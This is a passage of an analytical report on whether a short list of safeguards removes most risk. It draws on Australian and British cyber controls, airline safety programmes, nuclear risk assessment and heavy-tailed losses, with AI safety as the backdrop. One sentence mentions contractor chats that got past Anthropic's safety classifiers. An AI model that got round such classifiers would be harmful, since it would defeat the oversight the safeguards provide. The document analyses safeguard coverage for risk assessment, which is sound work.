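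Intruders seem to switch techniques. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) explains that the agency tightened its rules on approved programs partly because intruders were increasingly "living off the land", which means using legitimate software already on the victim's computers. A list of approved programs may let such software run. Switching techniques in this way could lower the 85 percent figure even if every organisation kept the same controls.

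ASD also can't count techniques in intrusions it never learns about. In its 2025 survey, only 35 percent of government bodies said they reported at least half of the incidents on their networks to ASD. The agency does some monitoring of its own, but the most skilled intruders are presumably the hardest to notice, so a count of known cases probably underrepresents them.

### Why four controls became eight

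In 2017 ASD doubled the list, which became the Essential Eight. The four new controls were daily backups, limits on macros (small programs inside Microsoft Office documents), removing risky features from applications such as web browsers, and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. According to iTnews, ASD had widened the guidance beyond targeted intrusions to cover ransomware, malicious insiders, business email fraud, attackers who want to destroy data, and threats to industrial control systems.

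Backups show why this required a longer list. They help a ministry a great deal if a criminal has encrypted its files, but do nothing if a spy has copied its secrets. They became essential because ASD was now trying to prevent different harms.

The original four controls could therefore have stayed just as effective against each kind of intrusion while removing a smaller share of the total harm. Suppose they stop 85 percent of the harm from targeted intrusions and 30 percent of the harm from everything else. They would remove about 80 percent of all harm if targeted intrusions caused 90 percent of it, but only 52 percent if targeted intrusions caused 40 percent.

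ASD's more recent wording is vaguer but easier to defend. ASD (2025) describes the Essential Eight as a minimum that can help mitigate most cyberthreats, but not all of them.

### How many agencies have the controls in place

ASD grades each of the eight controls from maturity level 0 to 3. Since July 2022, government departments and similar bodies have had to reach level 2 on all eight. ASD's 2025 survey, which also covered government-owned companies and other bodies without that obligation, found that 22 percent had done so. The figure was 15 percent in 2024 and 25 percent in 2023.

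| Share of government bodies at level 2 or higher | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patching applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Patching operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Restricting administrator accounts | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Approved programs only | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Restricting Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Hardening applications | 48% | 37% | 49% |
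| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |

The first four rows are the original controls. At most 46 percent of these bodies have all four at level 2, well over a decade after ASD first recommended them. If the four prevented 85 percent of the harm where they were fully in place and none elsewhere, and every body faced the same baseline risk, they would remove at most 39 percent of the harm across government (0.46 × 0.85). Weaker versions of the controls also give some protection, so the true reduction could be higher, but incomplete adoption can still keep it well below 85 percent.

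Organisations that fall short on one control also tend to fall short on others. The share of bodies that reached level 2 on all eight was 22 percent, but it would have been below 1 percent if success on each control were independent of success on the others. Old technology may be one common cause, since 59 percent said in the survey that it had affected their ability to implement the eight controls.

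In November 2023 ASD raised the requirements for level 2, for example by requiring multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away login details. An agency could therefore fall below level 2 without changing anything, so the drop after 2023 doesn't mean security got worse.

### Britain's five controls

The British government's certification scheme, Cyber Essentials, has five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and patching. Its aim is more modest than that of ASD's original four, because it is meant for common internet attacks that use readily available tools.

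Researchers at Lancaster University first evaluated the scheme in 2015. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later article by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, describes how they did it. They drew 200 software and hardware flaws at random from the 10,488 that a public database had listed over two years. They then studied four small businesses, including a finance firm and a hotel, by reviewing their networks and settings and interviewing staff. Of the 200 flaws, 137 affected at least one of the businesses. The researchers judged that the five controls would fully mitigate 95 of these (69.3 percent), partly mitigate 40 (29.2 percent) and do nothing about two. For 38 of the 40, protection depended on a supplier issuing a fix.

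The study assessed on paper how many flaws the controls would cover, without attacking these businesses. It assumed that they followed the guidance almost perfectly and installed fixes promptly, and it excluded phishing, insiders and targeted attacks.

Later accounts make the result sound stronger. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the British technology ministry (DSIT), cites the 2015 study as showing that the controls mitigated 99 percent of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, report that the 2015 study found complete mitigation for 131 of 200 vulnerabilities, or 66 percent, so the 99 percent presumably includes partial mitigation. They also call the 131 vulnerabilities "breaches" at one point, although a vulnerability leads to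 a breach only if somebody uses it to get in.

Attackers also don't choose flaws at random, an objection raised in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024). The paper cites an estimate that only about 5 percent of known flaws are ever exploited. That would be about seven of the 137, and all seven could be among the 42 that the controls didn't fully mitigate, or among the 95 that they did. The Lancaster figures therefore can't show what share of attacks the scheme would stop.

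Badva and colleagues came closer to answering that by starting from real incidents. A security company gave them reports on 50 breaches, 45 of which had enough detail to use. They diagrammed the attacker's steps in each one and marked where a control could have interrupted them. In 25 of the 45 incidents (56 percent), the five controls alone would have been enough to stop the earliest steps. When the count covered the whole first phase of each attack, the number fell to 17 (38 percent). In most of the remaining cases, the organisation would also have needed other measures, such as staff training or monitoring.

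The results depended heavily on how the attack began. In the count of earliest steps, the five controls alone were enough in 12 of the 13 incidents classed as exploiting a software flaw, but in only one of the 15 classed as phishing. A different mix of attacks could therefore change the overall figure a lot. At those rates, the controls would be enough in about 75 percent of cases if four fifths of attacks exploited flaws and the rest were phishing, and in about 24 percent if those shares were reversed.

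Patching was the most useful of the five controls in the Lancaster study but was relevant in the fewest incidents in this one (19 of 45). Much of that difference is probably because the Lancaster study started with a list of flaws, and patches exist to fix flaws.

The incident study also has weaknesses. Researchers who already know how an attack unfolded may find it easy to see what would have stopped it. The incidents also came from a single company and had all succeeded to some degree. If the victims already had some of the five controls, the sample would omit attacks that those controls stopped, making the scheme look less effective than it is.

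### Fewer claims among certified organisations

The British government's own evaluation relied mainly on surveys of 606 current or former users of Cyber Essentials and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the users, 82 percent were confident that the controls protect against common threats. This is weak evidence of protection, because organisations without a certificate were similarly confident about their security. Only 8 percent of users said that using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers had reduced incidents, and 57 percent said it was too hard to tell.

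The most striking result, reported by DSIT, is that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80 percent fewer insurance claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. Claims are a much better measure than confidence or theoretical coverage of attacks, because they usually follow a real loss.

But organisations choose whether to get certified, and DSIT acknowledges that those that do may be more inclined towards security. Users thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. Suppose 5 percent of uncertified organisations and 1 percent of certified ones make a claim in a year, a gap of 80 percent. If the certified organisations were careful enough that only 2 percent would have claimed without the scheme, it halved their claims, and if only 1 percent would have claimed, it had no effect.

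There is evidence that security data contain this kind of bias. Woods and Seymour describe a study of ransomware victims in which 69 percent of organisations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. Multi-factor authentication has no obvious effect on whether a victim can rebuild its systems after an attack. The more likely explanation is that organisations that use it are better prepared in other ways, including for recovery.

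The opposite bias is possible too. Banks and other financial firms invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them more. Comparing these firms with less attractive targets would make good controls look useless. The number of claims also doesn't show how large the losses were.

### What works outside the laboratory

Woods and Seymour looked for studies that linked security measures to outcomes in real organisations facing real attackers. They found 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academia. The studies differed too much in their security measures, statistics and outcomes for their results to be combined into one estimate, so Woods and Seymour looked for security measures that repeatedly ranked near the top.

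Reducing the attack surface ranked first across the studies. This means giving attackers fewer ways in, for example by closing unused network connections and switching off features nobody needs. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that hardened their systems this way were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Patching speed ranked second. The insurer Coalition found that customers running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to claim.

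This gives ASD's choice of controls some independent support, though nobody can confirm the 85 percent figure. Two of the four original controls were about patching, and a third, restricting administrator accounts, resembles the control that ranked second in Marsh's study.

One of the 18 studies comes close to directly testing a short list of controls. Gandal and colleagues surveyed firms about six easy measures, including a strong password policy, up-to-date software and two-factor authentication. Among firms that used all six, 42 percent reported a cyberattack in the past year, compared with 80 percent of other firms, a rate about 48 percent lower. If the measures caused that difference, they are valuable, but the reduction is well short of 85 percent. The firms also reported their own measures and attacks.

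Features of an organisation such as its size may affect how many incidents it has more than any of its controls do. In a study of companies that host websites, the number of internet addresses and domains each company managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. Large companies have more that can go wrong, so comparing their incident counts with those of small companies is a poor way to judge their safeguards.

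Woods and Seymour conclude that how well an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that laws requiring particular controls are unlikely to reduce risk. The first conclusion fits the data well. The second goes somewhat beyond the data, since the studies compared organisations rather than laws. It gets some support from Australia, where the government made the eight controls compulsory and most of its bodies still don't meet the standard. Woods and Seymour acknowledge in their review that almost all the evidence is correlational, that companies wrote most of the studies, and that researchers have mainly studied controls observable from outside a network.

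### Multi-factor authentication against ordinary and determined attackers

Among these controls, multi-factor authentication has some of the most impressive results. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) examined business accounts that showed suspicious activity. Over 99.99 percent of the accounts with multi-factor authentication stayed secure during the study. Dedicated apps protected accounts better than text-message codes, but both were much better than a password alone.

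The 99.99 percent is the share of protected accounts that stay secure. It doesn't measure how much the control reduces risk, because most unprotected accounts stay secure too. If attackers break into one in 10,000 protected accounts and one in 100 unprotected accounts, the control removes 99 percent of the risk. If they break into only one in 5,000 unprotected accounts, it removes half. Woods and Seymour report that the Microsoft team estimated a 99 percent reduction.

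Determined attackers get through more often. A study of Google accounts found that a check on the user's own device prevented 94 percent of phishing attacks but only 76 percent of targeted attacks. The failure rate was four times as high for targeted attacks, at 24 percent compared with 6 percent.

The results look much worse across whole organisations. Marsh compared eleven controls with insurance claims and found that multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer claims. Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers, and its analysis didn't adjust for other differences between organisations. Uneven adoption could also explain much of the weak association.

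Suppose an organisation has 500 accounts, and a control cuts each account's yearly chance of a break-in by 99 percent, from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. If every account has the control, the chance of at least one break-in in a year is about 5 percent. If staff leave it off 25 accounts, or 5 percent of the total, the chance rises to about 26 percent, roughly five times as high. This calculation treats the accounts as independent, and attackers who look for unprotected accounts would succeed more often.

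The contractor chats that bypassed Anthropic's classifiers were a gap in coverage of the same kind.

### The 2026 overhaul and faster attacks

ASD is replacing the Essential Eight. On 15 October 2026 it launched a broader framework, the ASD Essentials, with separate chapters for office computing, cloud services and the systems that run industrial equipment. It will maintain both frameworks during a transition. In June an ASD official told iTnews that the agency expected to retire the Essential Eight in about two years (*ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*). The official's main reason was that ASD had designed it for computers on an organisation's own premises, before cloud services became common.

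AI was another reason for the overhaul, though apparently not the main one. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) lists it alongside cloud computing as a technology that had made a fixed list of technical controls harder to apply. Under the new framework, organisations have more freedom in how they reach a security goal and receive separate ratings for different areas of their operations. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which publishes the magazine, said it was better to ask whether security actually works than whether an organisation ticked a box, but warned that answering the first question takes skilled assessors, who are in short supply. Anthropic faces a similar trade-off in replacing fixed lists of safeguards with arguments that it has contained a risk.

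ASD has called AI an "unprecedented" threat (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*, 2026), but its advice to defenders has changed little. In April ASD (2026) told organisations to keep the Essential Eight as part of their baseline, reduce their attack surface and "patch everyday". Later that month it argued that AI mainly helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster and doesn't introduce new tactics, so existing controls still slow attackers if organisations implement them properly.

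If that is right, the short list can stay the same, but each control has to work much faster. An organisation that installs fixes after 14 days is safe from attackers who need 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw. If AI cuts those 30 days to three, the organisation is exposed for 11 days.

AI could also change which fixes matter. Woods and Seymour argued in 2024 that requiring firms to patch everything would waste effort, because attackers never use about 95 percent of known flaws. ASD now advises organisations to consider installing every fix regardless of severity rating, since attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The 95 percent figure comes from a time when exploiting a flaw required scarce expertise, and it may fall as AI makes that work easier.

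## Short lists of causes in aviation and nuclear power

Airline crashes are much harder to miss than break-ins to computer networks, and investigators study almost every one, so aviation is a good place to look for a short list that worked. After a run of crashes in the mid-1990s, the US government and the airline industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to cut the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80 percent in ten years. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the fatality risk fell 83 percent from 1998 to 2008.

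Nuclear engineers also rank the causes of accidents, but reactors have had so few serious accidents that the engineers had to calculate the ranking instead of counting past accidents by cause.

### How the airline team chose its measures

CAST started with a list of past accidents, as Juran started with a list of defects. An FAA analyst who took part describes the method in AeroSafety World (2007), the magazine of the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation. The team listed the accidents from 1987 to 1996 that had killed someone or destroyed an airliner, and assigned each to one type. It began with the three types that had killed the most people: loss of control in flight, crashes during approach and landing, and "controlled flight into terrain", in which the crew of a working aircraft flies it into the ground.

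GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000) checked this choice against the 85 fatal accidents in American commercial aviation from 1988 to 1997.

| Cause | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | 26 (31%) | 567 (32%) |
| Controlled flight into terrain | 22 (26%) | 377 (21%) |
| Approach and landing | 10 (12%) | 133 (8%) |
| Runway collisions, weather, engines breaking apart | 9 (11%) | 154 (9%) |
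| Accidents at the gate or ramp | 12 (14%) | 12 (1%) |
| Sabotage | 1 (1%) | 270 (15%) |
| Fuel tank explosion | 1 (1%) | 230 (13%) |
| Structural problems and other causes | 4 (5%) | 13 (1%) |

The three main causes account for 68 percent of the accidents and 61 percent of the deaths, so the risk was concentrated. But two events, a bombing and a fuel tank explosion, caused 28 percent of the deaths. GAO also noted that because the target was a rate of fatal accidents, the team could have made quick progress by preventing gate accidents, such as propellers striking ground staff, even though each killed only one person. The team instead chose causes that killed more people.

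For each cause, a group of specialists reconstructed past crashes step by step and proposed measures that might have prevented them. The group on flight into terrain studied ten crashes and proposed 106 measures, each with an effectiveness score. Another group then assessed whether each measure was technically possible, affordable, quick enough and acceptable to the public. Finally, a permanent data team scored every accident by severity and estimated how much each measure would have reduced the risk of that accident.

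CAST's later rankings express severity in full planeloads. An accident that kills everyone aboard counts as one, and an accident that kills half of them counts as a half. Suppose three past accidents score 1, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 1.6. A terrain alarm would have had an 80 percent chance of preventing the first and no effect on the others, so it removes 0.8, or 50 percent of the risk. New training would have had a 50 percent chance of preventing the first and a 40 percent chance of preventing the second, so it removes 0.7, or 44 percent. Together they remove 69 percent rather than 94, because both help with the same crash. (The Lives Saved Tool handles salts and zinc tablets in the same way.)

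In commercial aviation, a short list of causes led to a long list of safeguards. Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *The CAST Framework and its Applicability to Cargo Operations* (2004) counts 752 possible measures, which the team combined into 87 packages. The team adopted 46 of these, including engine inspections, pilot training, maintenance procedures and cockpit alarms. It judged that the rest would cost a great deal for little extra safety. The list grew to 96 packages by 2016 (Commercial Aviation Safety Team, 2016) and to more than 100 by 2018.

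### How much of the fall the measures explain

The FAA doesn't show how it arrived at 83 percent, and other accounts of the programme give different figures. The best known is 73 percent, which CAST projected in 2004 for 2007 and AeroSafety World reported in 2007 as an achievement. That figure came from the data team's scoring, so it estimates what the measures would have done to the accidents of 1987 to 2000 and isn't based on a count of later crashes.

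Slides that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team produced in about 2008 do include a count of accidents, which shows that the fatal accident rate fell 82 percent between 1996 and 2007, based on five-year averages. This fall is close to the FAA's figure and somewhat better than the model predicted, but it includes the effect of everything else that changed over the period.

It also depends on the starting point. Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists 787 deaths on US air carriers from 1994 to 1996, the years that prompted the programme, and 21 in the next three years. The team could have caused little of that drop, because by April 2000 the programme had begun to put measures in place for just two of its six airline problems, according to GAO. After three unusually bad years, an improvement was likely even without the programme.

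Deaths averaged 22 a year from 2003 to 2007, which is 87 percent below the average for 1992 to 1996 but only 29 percent below the average for 1990 to 1993, before the run of crashes. Adjusting for growth in air travel would make both declines larger. Comparing 1998 with 2008 would show an increase, from one death to three.

Flying was getting safer around the world, too. Arnold Barnett found one passenger death per 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 and one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007, according to MIT News. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) describes a similar halving of the risk in each of the past five decades. If American risk would have halved anyway, an 83 percent fall means that something else removed about two thirds of the remaining risk. CAST's measures could account for much of that, but the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. The comparison may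 also understate CAST's effect, since other countries adopted many of its measures, which helped to lower the worldwide figure.

Fatal airline crashes are too rare to show which safety measures worked. American airlines had about six fatal accidents a year in the mid-1990s, so a measure that prevented a tenth of them would have prevented one every 20 months, an effect too small to distinguish from luck. GAO therefore recommended judging each measure by its effect on the incidents that usually come before a crash.

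The alarm that warns pilots of approaching terrain is a partial exception, because it protects against one easily recognised kind of crash. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working alarm of this type had ever crashed this way. This is impressive evidence for one safeguard, although airlines had started installing the alarms before CAST's group on terrain published its final report. They had fitted about 4,000 aircraft by the end of 1999.

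The perfect record ended in 2012, when the crew of a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia switched off the alarm, apparently thinking it was wrong, and hit a mountain. American airlines had a milder form of the same problem. Pilots' voluntary reports showed that crews were learning to ignore the system because of false alarms, and CAST adopted two further measures to reduce these alarms. A safeguard can need this kind of maintenance for decades after it seems finished.

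CAST's calculations also exclude attacks, which other officials handle. The 83 percent fall in fatality risk therefore leaves out the deadliest day in aviation history, which came in the same decade. On 11 September 2001, hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, more than died in all 85 fatal accidents in GAO's table.

The ranking of ordinary accidents changed as well. Loss of control had been the largest source of risk from 1987 to 2000, but the *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) ranks the failure of parts other than engines first. The chart has no entry for mid-air collisions. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. CAST had studied mid-air collisions years earlier as one of its remaining risks, but anyone who set priorities from the chart alone would have missed them.

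### Calculating accidents that have not happened

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had no list of reactor disasters to rank, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely such disasters were. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains that Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of a vast number of chains of failures and add them up. The result was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation. The NRC calls it the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. Kaplan and Garrick answered critics of this study with their "other" category.

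The method uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

Suppose an emergency pump fails if its motor is faulty (1 chance in 1,000), if someone has left a valve closed (1 in 2,000), or if it has no electricity. It loses electricity only if the grid is down (1 in 100) and the backup generator also fails (1 in 20), and the probability of both is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The fault tree adds the probabilities of the three causes to get 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.0005 = 0.002. If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the event tree gives the sequence "pipe breaks, pump fails" a probability of 0.001 × 0.002,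 or two in a million, per year.

Rasmussen's team gave every failure a probability, whereas earlier safety analysts had assumed that emergency systems with enough duplication would work. The team analysed two American reactors and put the chance of a melted core at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Small leaks, equipment faults and human error contributed more to that risk than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on.

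This was an improvement, but the team had little data for many of the numbers. According to the NRC, the executive summary presented the very low probabilities with a confidence that hid their uncertainty, and strong criticism led the commission to begin an outside review in 1977. The reviewers liked the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

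### Two ways to rank a safeguard

Once analysts have a set of sequences, they can measure how much each component matters. One measure, Fussell–Vesely importance, is the share of the total risk that comes from sequences in which the component fails. Another, risk achievement worth, is the factor by which the risk would rise if the component were certain to fail, and the two measures can rank components in opposite orders.

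Imagine a reactor with only two accident sequences:

- A long blackout happens once in 1,000 years, and the backup generators fail 9 percent of the time. The probability is 0.001 × 0.09 = 0.00009 a year.
- A pipe breaks once in 100 years, and the emergency pump fails once in 1,000 attempts. The probability is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 a year.

The total is 0.0001, or one meltdown in 10,000 years. It would rise to 0.00101 (0.001 + 0.00001) if the generators were certain to fail, and to 0.01009 (0.00009 + 0.01) if the pump were.

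| Component | Share of the risk | Increase in risk if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backup generators | 90% | 10 times |
| Emergency pump | 10% | 101 times |

An engineer with money to spend should improve the generators, since perfect ones would remove 90 percent of the risk. But neglecting the pump would be far more dangerous than neglecting the generators. The pump accounts for little of the risk because it already works so well, and the same is true of the content filters missing from Todd's list. A claim that a few safeguards remove most of the risk usually refers to how much of the remaining risk would go away if those safeguards were improved, so the other safeguards can still be important.

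Both measures also depend on the list of sequences being complete. Suppose the analysts overlooked a flood that happens once in 1,000 years, cuts off the grid and submerges the generators. The flood adds 0.001 to the yearly probability, so the true risk is 11 times as high as they thought. New generators that never break down but sit in the same basement would then remove only 8 percent of the true risk.

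### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened as intended and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. The emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators cut their flow because they wrongly concluded from a gauge that the reactor had too much water. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

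The Reactor Safety Study does fairly well on this test. It had warned that small leaks and human error mattered more than regulators thought. But its fault trees mostly covered equipment that failed to work and people who failed to act. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back a safeguard that was working. The reactor there also came from a different manufacturer than the two reactors in the study.

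In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they worked out what was happening in time. The lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A good system for sharing reports of near misses might have done more to prevent that accident than further calculation.

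Fukushima was closer to the imaginary flood. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Japanese plant off from the electricity grid, and its backup generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which its owner had prepared for a wave of about six metres. The water disabled all but one of the working generators. It also disabled switchgear, cooling pumps and the batteries at some reactors, and three cores melted.

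These were several layers of protection, but most of them depended on the water staying out, so this was a common-cause failure. The one generator that kept running was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground, and it saved the two reactors it could supply. Onagawa, a plant nearer to the earthquake but built higher above the sea, shut down safely.

The 1975 study had concluded that floods and other natural hazards added little to the risk. That may have been right for the two American plants it examined, neither of which faces a large tsunami risk. But the dominant accident sequences depend on a plant's site as well as its design. One of the two plants was a boiling-water reactor of the same general type as those at Fukushima, yet a Japanese operator who relied on the study's ranking would have focused on the wrong risks.

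The overall estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years is harder to test. American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies 0.25 meltdowns and a 22 percent chance of at least one, and Three Mile Island hardly refutes it. Worldwide, reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years by the time of Fukushima, which implies 0.7 meltdowns. There had been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the chance of three or more would be about 3 percent. If we leave out Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the study never claimed to cover, the chance of two or more would be about 16 percent. Half a century of operation is too short to show whether the estimate was right or several times too low.

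### A few accidents and most of the cost

Another approach is to study what accidents have cost instead of the calculated sequences. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette did this in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), using the largest collection of nuclear incidents and accidents then available. They found that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined, so preventing all the others would have removed less than a fifth of the total cost.

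They also found that the median cost of an accident fell after Three Mile Island to between a quarter and a third of what it had been, but the largest accidents made up a bigger share of the total cost. The industry seems to have got better at preventing ordinary accidents without improving as much at preventing extreme ones. The same pattern misled BP at Texas City on a much smaller scale.

There are good reasons not to read too much into these figures. The costs of the two largest accidents are rough estimates. In 2016 Japan's government raised its figure for Fukushima from 11 trillion yen to 21.5 trillion. The totals include both damage and the cost of decisions made afterwards, such as how many people to evacuate and for how long. Chernobyl's reactor had design flaws and lacked the strong containment building common elsewhere, so it is a doubtful guide to other reactors. Wheatley and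 colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure the effect of the safety improvements that followed Fukushima.

These objections affect forecasts of the next disaster more than the account of past ones. Even if Chernobyl and Fukushima had cost half as much, they would still make up about 70 percent of the total. But the two accidents don't show which few safeguards to choose, because they had little in common. Chernobyl began with a badly run test of an unstable reactor, and Fukushima began when a tsunami hit the plant.

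### Why AI is harder than airlines

CAST's list was testable because airlines had a lot of similar experience. American commercial aircraft flew 151 million hours from 1988 to 1997, and flight recorders preserved what happened in many of the crashes. The aircraft were so similar that a few orders for extra inspections applied to over 90 percent of the jet engines used by American airlines. The rate of fatal accidents on large airliners had also stayed fairly steady for three decades. A measure that would have prevented a crash in 1990 was therefore likely to prevent one in 2005.

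Airlines share much more safety information than the accident reports required by law. In the 1990s, American regulators introduced schemes that let pilots, mechanics and controllers report mistakes without punishment. By 2018, airlines responsible for 99 percent of the country's commercial flights were sending safety data to a shared database. CAST learned about the false terrain alarms this way, before they contributed to a crash.

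People use AI systems constantly and the companies keep logs, but outsiders can't pool those logs as the airlines pool theirs. AI systems also vary far more than airliners in design and use, and developers replace them within months. By the time researchers had collected ten years of accidents, as CAST did, almost none of the systems involved would still be in use.

Private flying is probably a closer comparison to AI than the airlines are. The FAA programme that set an 80 percent reduction target for airlines also covered small private aircraft, which had 98 percent of American fatal aviation accidents. Representatives of private aviation told GAO that the target was impossible without grounding the fleet, and the programme settled for a reduction of about 20 percent. Pilots' skills, aircraft and flying conditions varied too much, most of the aircraft had no flight recorders, and the FAA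 estimated the hours flown from a voluntary survey. In 2012 GAO still found the data too weak for a confident assessment of safety. Private flying had much the same short list of causes as the airlines, including loss of control, terrain and weather, but nobody could promise the same reduction in accidents.

Even airlines can't rely on their safety records when the technology changes enough. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) discusses changes so novel that nobody can extrapolate their effect on safety from current data. Much of AI is always too new for that kind of extrapolation.

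A programme like CAST's could still work for frequent AI harms such as fraud with cloned voices, if companies shared enough data, although criminals would adapt to safeguards, unlike aviation hazards such as mountains. It would be much less useful against a catastrophe. In 2016, CAST's guideline was to study a risk if it could be expected to cause an accident about once in 20 years. A danger as rare as the pandemic in the FRI forecast, at 0.3 percent a year, would not qualify under that guideline.

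## What rare extreme losses and changing risks do to the claim

A danger too rare for a programme like CAST's can still account for most of the expected harm. This depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution they become rarer slowly, so a few very large events cause a large share of the total harm.

The standard example is the Pareto law, which takes its name from the same economist as the 80/20 rule. If the smallest possible loss is 1 unit, the chance that a loss is larger than x is

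P(loss > x) = 1 ÷ x^α

Statisticians call α the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. Losses above 100 are 100 times rarer than losses above 10 when the index is 2, but only 10 times rarer when it is 1.

When α is above 1, the average loss is α ÷ (α − 1), and events larger than x contribute 1 ÷ x^(α − 1) of the expected harm. This exponent is one lower than in the first formula because an event's harm is proportional to its size. The table applies both formulas to events more than 1,000 times as large as the smallest.

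| Tail index | How common events above 1,000 are | Their share of expected harm | Harm removed by stopping everything smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 | 1 in 1,400 | 71% | 29% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 4,000 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At an index of 1.05, a safeguard that stops every event of size 1,000 or less prevents over 99.9 percent of incidents but only 29 percent of the harm. At an index of 2, the same safeguard prevents nearly all of the incidents and the harm.

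Past incidents may not show the difference. A record of 500 incidents at an index of 1.05 has about a 70 percent chance of containing no event above 1,000. The average loss in such a record would typically be about 6 units, while the true average is 21. This would happen even in a complete record without the reporting biases that affect AI incident databases.

The 71 percent figure is fragile because it assumes the law holds for events far larger than anyone has seen. Half of the expected harm at that index comes from events more than a million times as large as the smallest. If events that large can't happen, the share of harm from events more than 1,000 times as large as the smallest falls from 71 to 41 percent.

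### When a percentage has no value

When losses have a tail index of 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. A safeguard that stops only the smaller events removes a finite amount from that infinite average. If a safeguard stops some of the extreme events, the percentage of loss it removes is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

Infinite averages can come from ordinary calculations. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the example of dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1. Half of the results are below 2, but the average never settles, however many numbers you pick, because a huge result eventually raises it.

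No real loss is infinite, since there is only so much money to lose and only so many people to harm. Chen and Wang accept this, but point out that infinite-mean models often fit the available data better, and that imposing a maximum loss can give unstable or misleading answers. Suppose the tail index is 0.7 and analysts want the share of harm that comes from events above 1,000. That share is 53 percent if the largest possible event is 10,000, 89 percent if it is 1 million, and 99 percent if it is 1 billion. The result depends largely on the chosen maximum, which may be little more than a guess. SaferAI's cyber models have this problem because they put an upper limit on every estimate.

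Two kinds of claim still make sense when losses have a heavy tail. The first is that a safeguard halves the frequency of events of every size, which removes half of the expected harm whatever the maximum loss is. The tail matters only when a safeguard works better on some sizes than on others, which is probably the usual case. The second is that a safeguard halves the yearly chance of a loss above, say, $10 billion. This claim concerns one point on the curve that Kaplan and Garrick preferred to a single number, and it doesn't require an estimate of the average loss.

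### Concentrated losses and concentrated causes

Heavy tails can also favour a short list of safeguards. If a few extreme events cause most of the harm, preventing those events removes most of the risk, even if thousands of small ones still happen. But a short list is enough only if the extreme events share a few causes that people can address.

The 80/20 rule makes it easy to confuse losses with causes. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of about 1.16, the largest 20 percent of events account for 80 percent of the harm, and the largest 1 percent account for 53 percent. These figures rank events by size after they have happened. Juran ranked kinds of defect, which is more useful for prevention because a factory can fix a faulty process but can't choose to prevent only its most expensive accidents.

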